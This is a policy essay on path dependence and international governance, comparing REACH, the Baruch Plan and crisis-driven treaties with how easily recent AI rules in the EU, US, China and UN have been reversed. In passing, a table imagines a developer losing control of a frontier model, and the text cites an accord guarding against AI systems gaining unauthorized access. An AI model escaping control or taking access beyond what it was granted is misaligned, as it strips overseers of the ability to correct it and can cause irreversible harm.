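The EU's old chemicals law had much the same flaw as the American law of 1976. Companies had to test a new substance before selling even small amounts, but substances reported as on the market between January 1971 and September 1981 counted as "existing" and largely escaped testing. The European Commission's *REACH in brief* (2007) put their number at more than 100,000. Officials had to show that an existing substance was dangerous before they could restrict it, and after 1993 they selected only about 140 for a full assessment.

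REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals) replaced 40 earlier legal acts with a single system. A company that makes or imports more than one tonne a year of any substance, old or new, must register it and supply safety data. Without the data, it may not sell the substance. The 2009 article *REACH: Toward the Safer Management of Chemicals* describes this reversal of the burden of proof as the law's most distinctive feature.

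Companies had until 2010 to register the existing substances they sold in the largest amounts, until 2013 for medium amounts, and until 2018 for the rest. By the last deadline they had registered about 21,500 substances. The American regulator is still working through its backlog a few chemicals at a time, whereas the EU gave most of the work to the companies and let them do it in parallel.

The EU could replace its old rules partly because no single government could block the change. The law needed a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member states, and once passed, it applied in all of them.

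The old system also had few defenders. Environmental groups disliked the exemption for existing substances, and companies disliked the expensive tests for new ones. The European Commission blamed the system for holding back innovation and leaving European industry behind its American and Japanese rivals. According to the recitals of the European Union's REACH regulation, the older acts had also led to differences between national laws that inconvenienced companies selling across borders. EUbusiness' *REACH EU chemicals policy Q&A* lists improving the industry's competitiveness as one of the Commission's two main aims for the new law.

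The industry still did not welcome the new law. In September 2003 the leaders of Britain, France and Germany wrote to the Commission to warn about the burden on manufacturers. The Commission then weakened its draft, which cut the estimated direct cost to industry over 11 years from 12.6 billion euros to 2.3 billion. Such concessions won enough support for the reform but left gaps. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, in *REACH: An opportunity for more consumer protection*, welcomed the duty to replace highly dangerous substances with less dangerous ones but criticised the extent of the exemptions. It had also wanted more protection for consumers from substances produced in small amounts. Regulators later found that many companies had registered substances without all the required data.

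REACH is the clearest counterexample to the claim that grandfathering cannot be undone. It removed a privilege that covered more than 100,000 substances and had lasted 25 years. But it did so within one legal order with a legislature and courts. South Korea and Turkey later adopted similar laws, but the United States did not. REACH is therefore strong evidence against premise 1 of the historical argument if that premise means that early rules can never be removed. It provides little evidence about premise 2, which concerns the difficulty of replacing rules worldwide.

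### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. Its inspectors could go anywhere to look for violations, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and give up those it had, but only after the control system was working.

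The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before any system of control was set up. In December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without them. *You need to know about the Baruch plan* recounts that the talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and that the commission was dissolved in 1952.

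Path dependence explains little of this failure. If old rules were the main obstacle to new ones, agreement should have been relatively easy in 1946. Scientists had produced the first nuclear chain reaction less than four years before Baruch spoke, and there was not yet a treaty on atomic energy to replace, a civilian nuclear industry to protect or an established body of inspectors to reorganise.

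The main obstacle was that neither side trusted the other to keep its part of the bargain. The United States wanted inspections first, because the Soviet Union could have gone on building a bomb in secret after the Americans destroyed theirs. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first, because otherwise it would have exposed its military sites to inspectors and given up its own programme while the Americans were still armed. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, so he may not have been willing to accept control on any terms.

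A defender of path dependence could reply that some earlier choices did matter, since the United States had spent about two billion dollars on its bomb and the Soviet Union was defending the veto it had obtained in the UN Charter. But the Charter was only a year old, and the Soviet Union valued the veto because it expected to lose most votes at the United Nations. It would have had that reason however new the rule was.

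*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other powerful technologies. It finds that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support, although much of it may be weak or insincere. The blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that a single powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial measures. The later history of nuclear inspections fits that conclusion, but the partial measures achieved less than Baruch had wanted, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

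The failure of the Baruch Plan shows that rivalry can defeat an agreement even when there are almost no existing rules to replace. Reformers therefore cannot assume that clearing away old rules or acting early will be enough to secure agreement. It also means that sceptics of a reset cannot count every failed attempt at global control as evidence of lock-in.

### Technologies that governments and companies gave up

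Some writers look for precedents in abandoned technologies rather than replaced rules. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of global AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of delayed or abandoned technologies. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) describes some of them, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and a design by the physicist Edward Teller for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Governments also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

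Maas argues that people underestimate how often this happens. The weapons that arms control failed to stop are better known than those that were never built. It is also easy to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology would never have worked. He thinks arms control has a better record than one would expect if states pursued every strategic advantage.

The obvious objection is that many of these projects may have failed because they were too expensive or did not work well. Maas accepts this for some of them, and cites cost as one reason for the end of nuclear-powered aircraft. Other cases are weaker than he suggests. He attributes the decline of the electric car after 1900 to a view of petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. But batteries were heavy and gave a short range, petrol was cheap, and from 1912 electric starters spared drivers from cranking the engine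 by hand. He also credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War, but the United States stopped seeding clouds over South-East Asia in 1972, five years before governments signed the treaty against such methods.

A case is useful evidence of restraint only if somebody gave up a technology that they could have had and expected to be worth having. South Africa meets that standard, since it built six nuclear bombs before dismantling them around 1990. Its motives were mixed, though, because the end of the Cold War had made the bombs less useful and the country wanted to end its isolation. A state may also only pretend to give up a technology. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and most states later joined a treaty against them, but the Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme.

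The list also cannot show how common restraint is, because nobody has a count of all the comparable technologies that people did pursue. If the 160 cases came from 500 serious opportunities, restraint would be fairly common, but if they came from 50,000, it would be very rare. Maas's point about forgotten cases does not settle the question, because people also forget many failed and unprofitable projects.

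Maas is cautious about applying the record of past restraint to AI. Restraint was easier when a technology needed many years of work before it made money, when one institution controlled the whole project, or when the public disliked the technology. He finds these conditions absent or weaker for AI. The difference in earnings seems especially important. A government that cancelled a nuclear-powered aircraft saved money, whereas a company that stops developing frontier AI gives up revenue from products that customers already use.

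Giving up a technology, like the proposed moratorium on robotic weapons, is not a reset, because it need not replace any existing law. Teller's giant bomb remained a design because nobody decided to build it. Mechanical sawmills were rare in England for centuries because, according to Maas, people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. When governments did use law, they usually added a treaty on one subject, as they did with biological weapons. Even the convincing cases on Maas's list are therefore no evidence that a global reset is possible, though they suggest that a government or group of governments can sometimes stop a technology without one.

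## Whether a crisis makes a fresh start possible

Premise 3 of the case against a reset is that shocks such as wars and disasters seldom lead governments to replace old rules with new ones. But many people who want strict rules for AI expect that a bad enough accident would make governments accept what they now refuse. Both sides can cite history. Bretton Woods followed a depression and a war, but after the financial crisis of 2008 governments mostly adjusted the rules they had.

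### Critical junctures and near misses

In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), the political scientists Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a period when people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a given outcome. Suppose a finance minister's decisions normally have a 5% chance of changing how banks operate in the long run. If the chance rises to 50% in the year after a banking collapse and then drops back, that year is a critical juncture. The longer such a period lasts, the more likely the old constraints are to return.

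This differs from the urn model, in which a run of small random draws determines the outcome. Arthur imagined an island where drivers pick a side of the road more or less at random until one side prevails. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in Europe political decisions often determined the side. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to the Netherlands, Germany and elsewhere. The outcome of a juncture therefore depends heavily on who is powerful at the time.

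A juncture is also specific to a particular institution. One that transforms a country's party system may leave its type of government unchanged, and many institutions survive even a general upheaval. This makes a global reset harder, because it would require junctures in many areas of law, and in most major states, within the same few years.

Capoccia and Kelemen count an episode as a juncture even when nothing changed, as long as people seriously considered a change that could have happened and then rejected it. Researchers who study only the crises that led to reform will overestimate the effect of crises. In earlier work on Europe between the world wars, Capoccia avoided this mistake by including democracies that came close to collapse and recovered. In *Critical junctures*, Capoccia (2016) lists such near misses among the patterns that can have a long-term impact on institutions.

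### The Chernobyl conventions

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant exploded on 26 April 1986. Exactly five months later, IAEA members opened two conventions for signature. One obliges states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and the other obliges them to cooperate in arranging help. Diplomats had negotiated both in four months. The first came into force that October and now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

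Few treaties have moved so fast, but the negotiators had earlier work to build on. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) recounts that governments had worked on an emergency assistance agreement in the 1960s and concluded that it was unattainable. Interest revived after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. Governments expected a treaty to take a long time, so they settled for advisory guidelines that might later become the basis for one. The IAEA issued guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on notification in 1985.

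The shock still mattered, because the guidelines alone had not produced a treaty. Three Mile Island released little radiation beyond the plant, but fallout from Chernobyl crossed much of Europe, and Swedish monitors raised the alarm before the Soviet government did. A duty to warn neighbouring countries was an obvious response that required little of governments.

The conventions replaced only two sets of non-binding guidelines, which were one and two years old, and left each state free to decide how safe its reactors should be. A binding convention on reactor safety came in 1994, eight years after the accident. It relies on national reports and peer review, and has no penalties.

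The Fukushima accident of 2011 nearly led governments to amend the 1994 convention. They had an established forum and a written proposal from Switzerland, which would have set stricter safety aims for new reactors and required upgrades to existing ones. But the United States and others opposed the amendment, and in 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* notes that governments also improved the peer reviews.

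### Chatham House's case for preparing

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in the Chatham House research paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid progress on international AI rules may become possible only after a crisis. They think better summits will not overcome the present obstacles. The United States and China put national advantage first, private companies hold most of the information, and governments disagree about basic facts. Regulators also have little money. Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues estimate is less than the major developers spend in a week.

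A crisis changes a government's calculation by raising the harm it expects from inaction. Suppose a government thinks a treaty would lose it 10 units of advantage and prevent 4 units of harm, so it refuses. If an accident persuades it that the treaty would prevent 12 units of harm, it accepts, although it would lose as much advantage as before. Wilkinson and colleagues stress that they do not want a crisis and call their approach second-best.

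They rely on published material and 2025 interviews with crisis experts, and examine three cases that differ in scale and type of response.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 is the main example of a crisis that led to new rules. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at about the same time. Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to lend to banks and guarantee their debts. The G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for economic coordination. Governments turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system. New international standards, known as Basel III, required banks to hold more capital against losses, and the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act.

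The second case is WannaCry, a malicious program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of the trusts that run services for Britain's National Health Service and cost the NHS £92 million. Private companies and the new National Cyber Security Centre led the British response, and Britain later centralised its handling of such emergencies.

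The WannaCry attack had much less effect internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues concede this, but believe it helped to clarify which targets, such as hospitals, states should leave alone. Even that may overstate its effect, because a UN expert group had already agreed on norms for cyberspace in 2015, two years before the attack, and the group's successor broke up without agreement in June 2017, a month after it.

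COVID-19 shows that even a very deadly crisis may not bring governments together. It killed far more people than the other two crises, with estimates of excess deaths between 19.2 and 36.3 million. The WHO declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not enforce a common response. Governments chose very different policies, competed for vaccines and argued about where the virus came from.

Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the success of the financial response to four conditions:

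- The harm hit all the major powers in similar ways.
- Capable institutions already existed.
- Experts understood the cause and had a shared language for it.
- Officials had enough authority to act quickly.

If they are right, the type of crisis matters more than its size, since the deadliest of the three had the worst international response.

Governments can prepare some of these conditions in advance. The paper recommends drafting treaties before they are needed, giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, building tools to shut down dangerous systems, and setting up hotlines between rival governments. Its example of a ready-made agreement is the American-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons, which existed years before the Kigali Amendment of 2016. This is an odd example for the paper's thesis, because patient bargaining produced that amendment and no sudden disaster preceded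 it.

### Why shocks strengthen existing institutions

The most important finding for a global reset is that the financial crisis "primarily empowered institutions that already existed". Several of them came out of earlier crises. Finance ministers set up the G20 and the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. The committee that wrote Basel III dates from 1974, when central banks were dealing with the failure of the German bank Herstatt. It had written two sets of capital standards before Basel III.

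Time probably explains much of this. If public attention lasts a year, an organisation that already has staff and a legal mandate can act within that time, while a new one may still be looking for offices. After Chernobyl, too, governments could negotiate at the IAEA and draw on recent guidelines.

However, many institutions already exist when any modern crisis begins, so some are bound to gain from it. A better test would compare similar crises with and without a suitable institution. COVID-19 also fits the theory poorly, because the WHO was over 70 years old and already administered binding rules on disease outbreaks, the International Health Regulations. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that the WHO was too weak to coordinate a response. That is plausible, but it explains little unless we can tell before a crisis which institutions are strong enough.

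A shock can also produce new institutions, as the founding of the International Monetary Fund shows, though that took a world war and one dominant economy.

An old institution can act quickly in a crisis. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. The order bound all UN members immediately, without ratification. It is probably the best example of a shock producing strict worldwide rules within weeks, but the Council could issue it only because governments had given it the power to do so in 1945. The order added to each country's criminal law and left nearly all of the existing law in place.

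### What three cases cannot show

Wilkinson and colleagues observe that international rules have rarely come from foresight alone. That could be true even if most crises lead to no new rules. Suppose that 10 out of 100 crises each led to a major reform, and that two more reforms happened without a crisis. Then 83% of the reforms (10 of 12) would have followed a crisis, but only 10% of the crises would have led to reform. Someone who is waiting for a crisis needs to know how often crises lead to reform, and researchers cannot estimate that from three cases they chose for their variety.

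A disaster is not always necessary, either. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that chlorofluorocarbons caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The hole had alarmed people, but negotiators relied more on forecasts of harm than on harm already done.

Rules made in a hurry can be bad. The Security Council's 2001 order did not define terrorism, and some governments adopted definitions broad enough to use against their opponents. Emergency rules also tend to suit the people who write them. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that poorer countries suffered from the financial crisis but had little say in the rules that followed.

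Reforms made after a crisis can also be weakened or delayed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter supervision on American banks with at least 50 billion dollars in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to 250 billion, although regulators could still apply some of the stricter rules to banks with over 100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about 209 billion, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that looser standards had hindered supervision of the bank. The Basel Committee finished the last part of Basel III only in 2017, and several major economies missed the January 2023 deadline for applying it.

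### The Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 eventually led to a treaty. Governments decided in 2021 to negotiate one, and the World Health Assembly, the WHO's decision-making body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) reports that a committee had approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States had left the talks after announcing its withdrawal from the WHO.

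The treaty's firmest promise concerns medical supplies. According to "The World and Japan" Database (2025), participating manufacturers would sign contracts to give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that and reserve the rest for sale at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute these supplies by risk and need.

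Other duties are looser. Each country must draw up plans to prevent and detect outbreaks, but only as its resources and national law allow. The parties can issue guidelines on prevention, but these are non-binding under the treaty text (WHO, 2025). The negotiators' last dispute was over whether governments could force companies to share their manufacturing know-how. They settled it with a footnote defining "as mutually agreed" to mean that any such transfer is voluntary.

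The agreement is a clear case of layering. It uses the International Health Regulations to decide when there is a pandemic emergency, and it reaffirms existing trade rules on patents. Its system for sharing samples of dangerous germs has to complement an earlier arrangement for influenza.

That sample-sharing system has also held up the whole treaty. States cannot sign the treaty until the Assembly adopts an annex on the system, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect. The annex was due in May 2026. Developing countries want a guaranteed share of the resulting medicines in return for samples and genetic data. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Algeria, speaking for the African group, told negotiators in November that neither side of the bargain could come at the other's expense.

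Urgency has since faded. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that after a round of talks in September, some delegations saw no reason to rush. The same month, one of the treaty's architects warned about delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). Governments now aim to finish the annex in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). That would be more than seven years after the WHO declared the emergency.

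The existing rules changed faster after the same shock. In June 2024 the WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations, adding the "pandemic emergency" as a new level of alert. Such amendments bind every state that does not reject them in time. These took effect for most countries in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. The new treaty was still not open for signature by then.

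### Which AI incidents would meet the conditions

The table uses rough judgements to rate some possible AI incidents on three of the four conditions. It leaves out the fourth, officials' authority to act quickly, because that depends more on the country than on the incident.

| Possible incident | Do the major powers share the harm? | Would they agree on the cause? | Is a capable institution ready? |
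|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems fail in several large banks and credit freezes | Probably | Probably, after some weeks | Yes, central banks and the Financial Stability Board |
| Someone uses AI to help create a disease that spreads worldwide | Yes | Perhaps not, given the dispute over COVID-19 | Partly, since the WHO can advise but not enforce |
| An autonomous weapon kills another country's soldiers | No, one side is the victim | Unlikely | No |
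| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Only if the damage spreads widely | Uncertain, since the developer holds most of the evidence | Barely, since AI safety institutes have few powers |

Wilkinson and colleagues likewise expect the best results from economic and infrastructure crises that hit all the major powers equally. But a banking failure would probably lead financial regulators to write rules about AI in banks. It would give them little reason to limit the training of frontier models, and they have no authority to do so. A loss of control over a frontier model is the incident most relevant to strong AI governance, but it meets these conditions much less well. It might also do irreversible damage before anyone could negotiate.

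Two developments in 2026 give some idea of how governments react to smaller alarms: the Trump administration's voluntary scrutiny of frontier models, which followed worries about cybersecurity, and the September call for mandatory testing.

Cybersecurity meets some of the conditions well, because it has respected experts and established national agencies, but the harm is less evenly shared. A model that finds weaknesses in software threatens everyone, but it also gives an advantage to the country whose companies built it. That may be one reason the American measures stayed national and voluntary, and neither the United States nor China joined the September call. Governments took both steps without waiting for a catastrophe, so alarm alone can prompt some action, but neither step has yet produced a binding international rule.

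## Which AI rules are already hard to reverse

The rules on crops, chemicals and domain names gained defenders over decades. Most rules written specifically for AI are less than five years old, and some of the best known do not yet apply. Few people have built a business or a career on these AI rules, so if increasing returns make rules harder to reverse, the effect should still be weak here.

One can judge how hard a set of AI rules is to reverse by looking at what people have invested in it, who would defend it, what reversing it would cost, and whether anyone has already reversed it. The record of actual reversals is the best evidence because assessing the other three factors involves some guesswork.

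### The AI Act and its delay

The EU modelled its AI Act on its product-safety law. Since 1985 it has regulated many goods, such as toys and lifts, by setting broad safety requirements in law and leaving the technical detail to private standards bodies. If a manufacturer follows an official "harmonised" standard, authorities presume that it complies with the law.

The Act applies this method to "high-risk" AI. This category covers safety components in products that already need outside inspection, such as many medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission proposed this design in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The design fits general-purpose models poorly because they have no fixed use, so Parliament and the Council added a separate chapter for them.

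The Act's design made it depend on standards that did not yet exist. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked two European standards bodies in May 2023 to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and another in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the Act. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for sensitive uses would have started to apply. The amending law, which postponed much of the Act, took eight months to adopt, compared with three years for the Act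 itself.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the omnibus, blames late standards and slow preparations by national governments for "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". It made several changes:

- The high-risk rules for sensitive uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.
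- Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- Most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery.
- The Act now also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of identifiable people without their consent, if the systems are meant for this or lack adequate safeguards.

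The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gave itself more time. Her complaint suggests that much of the original design survived.

Path dependence explains this result fairly well. Postponing the rules was easy because neither companies nor governments had finished preparing for them. Replacing the product-safety design would have been harder, since the standards, the inspection bodies and the older product laws all use the same categories. Capoccia expects categories used in this way to resist change. But legislators may also have kept the design because they liked it. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* reports that Parliament and the Council restored some obligations that the Commission had wanted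 to relax.

Repealing the whole Act would also allow 27 countries to write their own AI laws, so even a company that dislikes the Act might prefer to keep it.

The delay also enlarges an exemption for existing products. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start can stay there without meeting them until its design changes significantly. Under the European Union regulation, the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. Companies therefore have up to 16 more months to bring exempt systems to market.

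A similar exemption left American regulators with tens of thousands of unreviewed chemicals. The AI exemption will probably lapse sooner, because developers change software more often than manufacturers change a chemical. But it gives companies a reason not to improve old systems.

The omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Nearly 1,000 participants helped write a code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance. The EU's AI Office has an interest in keeping these rules, and the omnibus expanded its role to include supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

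### An order revoked and a voluntary accord

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The order had required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of safety tests. Trump could revoke it with a signature because it had never gone through Congress. Companies had also had only fifteen months to adapt their business to it.

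Some of Biden's AI policy lasted. The AI Safety Institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the threshold of 10^26 operations reappeared in California's and New York's laws on frontier developers. A category can thus remain in use after the rule that introduced it ends, perhaps because legislators find it convenient to use a number companies already know.

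In September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unauthorized access (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

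Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments of the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December 2026, each is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

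For now, a company could leave the accord with little consequence beyond embarrassment. That may change if the audits become routine, because auditors would then have an income to protect and companies that pay for audits might want their rivals to pay too. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and the same auditors could do that work. A voluntary promise could therefore help build support for a binding rule, but the first deadline has not yet passed.

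### State laws and the attempts to override them

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so most of its binding AI rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties from January 2027. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

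When states copy a law, companies gain less from fighting it in any one of them. Suppose a company spends 10 units of money on a safety framework and 1 more on filing it in each state that requires one. If only one state has such a law, repeal saves the company 11. If three states have it, repeal in one saves only 1, while a federal law overriding all three saves 13. Opponents of these laws therefore have good reason to focus on the federal government.

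Efforts to block state AI laws have had little success in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI models.

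A Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives drafted a bill to override state AI laws for three years. A safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the bill would also write some existing federal AI programmes into law.

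The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to persist but thinks a federal standard is possible.

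These failed attempts are better evidence of veto points than of increasing returns. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and Congress can override one only if both chambers agree. The state laws might have survived even if no company had spent anything on complying with them.

A state can still repeal its own law, as Colorado did. In 2024 it passed what supporters called the country's first comprehensive AI law, which aimed to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. In May 2026, weeks before the law would have taken effect, the governor signed a bill that replaced it. The new law drops several duties for developers and companies that use AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). It focuses on transparency and consumer rights when automated tools influence important decisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower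 Statute*, 2026). It should take effect in January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

Retreats from regulation seem to spread between governments too. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links Colorado's decision to replace its law to the same worries about overregulation that lay behind the federal attempts to override state laws and the EU's delay. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that a federal proposal in July still singled out the Colorado law, which had already been repealed.

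Companies also challenge state laws in court. Minnesota banned AI tools that create realistic nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued days before the ban took effect on 1 August 2026, and the US Justice Department supported the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The company appealed.

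### China's rules for particular services

China regulates AI mainly through a series of rules for particular services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads this work. Rules on recommendation algorithms came first, in 2022, followed by rules on synthetic media and on generative AI. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated content. In December 2025 the regulator published draft rules for AI companions, and in April 2026 ten government departments issued a trial guideline on ethics reviews.

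The sequence is an example of layering, and some of the rules depend on others. Many providers must file details of their algorithms with the regulator, and the 2026 guideline links ethics reviews to these filings. If officials abolished the filing system, they would have to rewrite the later rules that rely on it.

In China, several departments share the work of regulating AI and would probably defend it. China had also written more than 50 AI standards by early 2026. But its AI rules are formally easy to reverse, because the departments that issued most of them can change them without a vote in the legislature.

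Chinese regulators have changed course quickly before. Their April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules would have made providers guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, three months later, required only effective measures to improve accuracy. The University of Turku's account, which runs to early 2026, describes many additions to the Chinese system but no repeal of a major rule. The lack of repeals could be a sign of lock-in, but the government may still want the rules.

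### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI, and a Global Dialogue where governments, companies and others discuss how to govern AI. Neither can make binding rules.

The United States voted against the list of panel members in February 2026, but the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2. A majority of the Assembly could close either body, so in principle both are easy to reverse. But the many governments that belong to none of the main international AI initiatives have reason to defend them. Similar support helped entrench the WHO's regional offices, though that took decades.

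### What the reversals have in common

| Rules | Investment so far | Likely defenders | What reversal takes | Reversed yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, high-risk AI** | Standards work, national authorities, some company preparation | Parliament, standards and inspection bodies | A new EU law | Partly: delayed by 12 to 16 months and narrowed |
| **EU, general-purpose models** | A code of practice, a supervisor, over a year of compliance | The AI Office, Parliament | A new EU law | No |
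| **US executive order of 2023** | Agency work, some company reporting | Few people with power after the 2024 election | One signature | Yes, after 15 months |
| **White House Accord** | Very little | Perhaps auditors, later | A decision by a company or the president | No, but the first deadlines are still ahead |
| **California, New York and Illinois** | Safety frameworks and reporting systems | State governments, privacy and safety groups | Repeal in each state, or an act of Congress | No |
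| **Colorado's 2024 law** | Preparation only | Too few to save it | A new state law | Yes, before it took effect |
| **China's service rules** | Filing systems, standards, review committees | The regulator and other departments | A decision by the departments, for most rules | No major repeal by early 2026 |
| **UN panel and Dialogue** | A small panel and some meetings | Governments with few other forums | A majority vote | No |

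Governments reversed or delayed only rules that had not started to apply or that depended on one president. The rules that have applied for a year or more, and need the consent of a legislature to change, are still in place. Investment or vetoes could have protected these rules, but eight cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

The timing of compliance costs may matter. A company that has already paid to comply with a rule has some reason to keep it, especially if new competitors would have to spend the same, but a company that has yet to pay has a reason to oppose it. The Commission expected its wider package of digital reforms, which also covered data protection and cybersecurity, to save EU businesses up to 5 billion euros by 2029. Much of the spending on AI compliance was still to come, so the Act had given companies more reason to lobby for a delay than to oppose one.

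AI rules so far therefore give only modest support to Premise 1 of the case against a reset. The survival of the product-safety design and the computing threshold suggests that the rules' categories may be becoming entrenched. But governments have several times postponed, narrowed or abolished the rules themselves within two years.

### The race between regulators and the industry

Even if AI rules are easy to change today, companies may become strong enough to prevent stricter ones. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025), a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes regulation as a race between policymakers and a growing industry.

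The argument is that much of a new technology's effect on society becomes clear only when people use it widely, so policymakers learn what rules they need as the industry grows. But growth also gives the industry political power, through more employees who vote, more districts that depend on it, more money and perhaps a more sympathetic public. By the time policymakers know which rule would be best, they may be unable to pass it.

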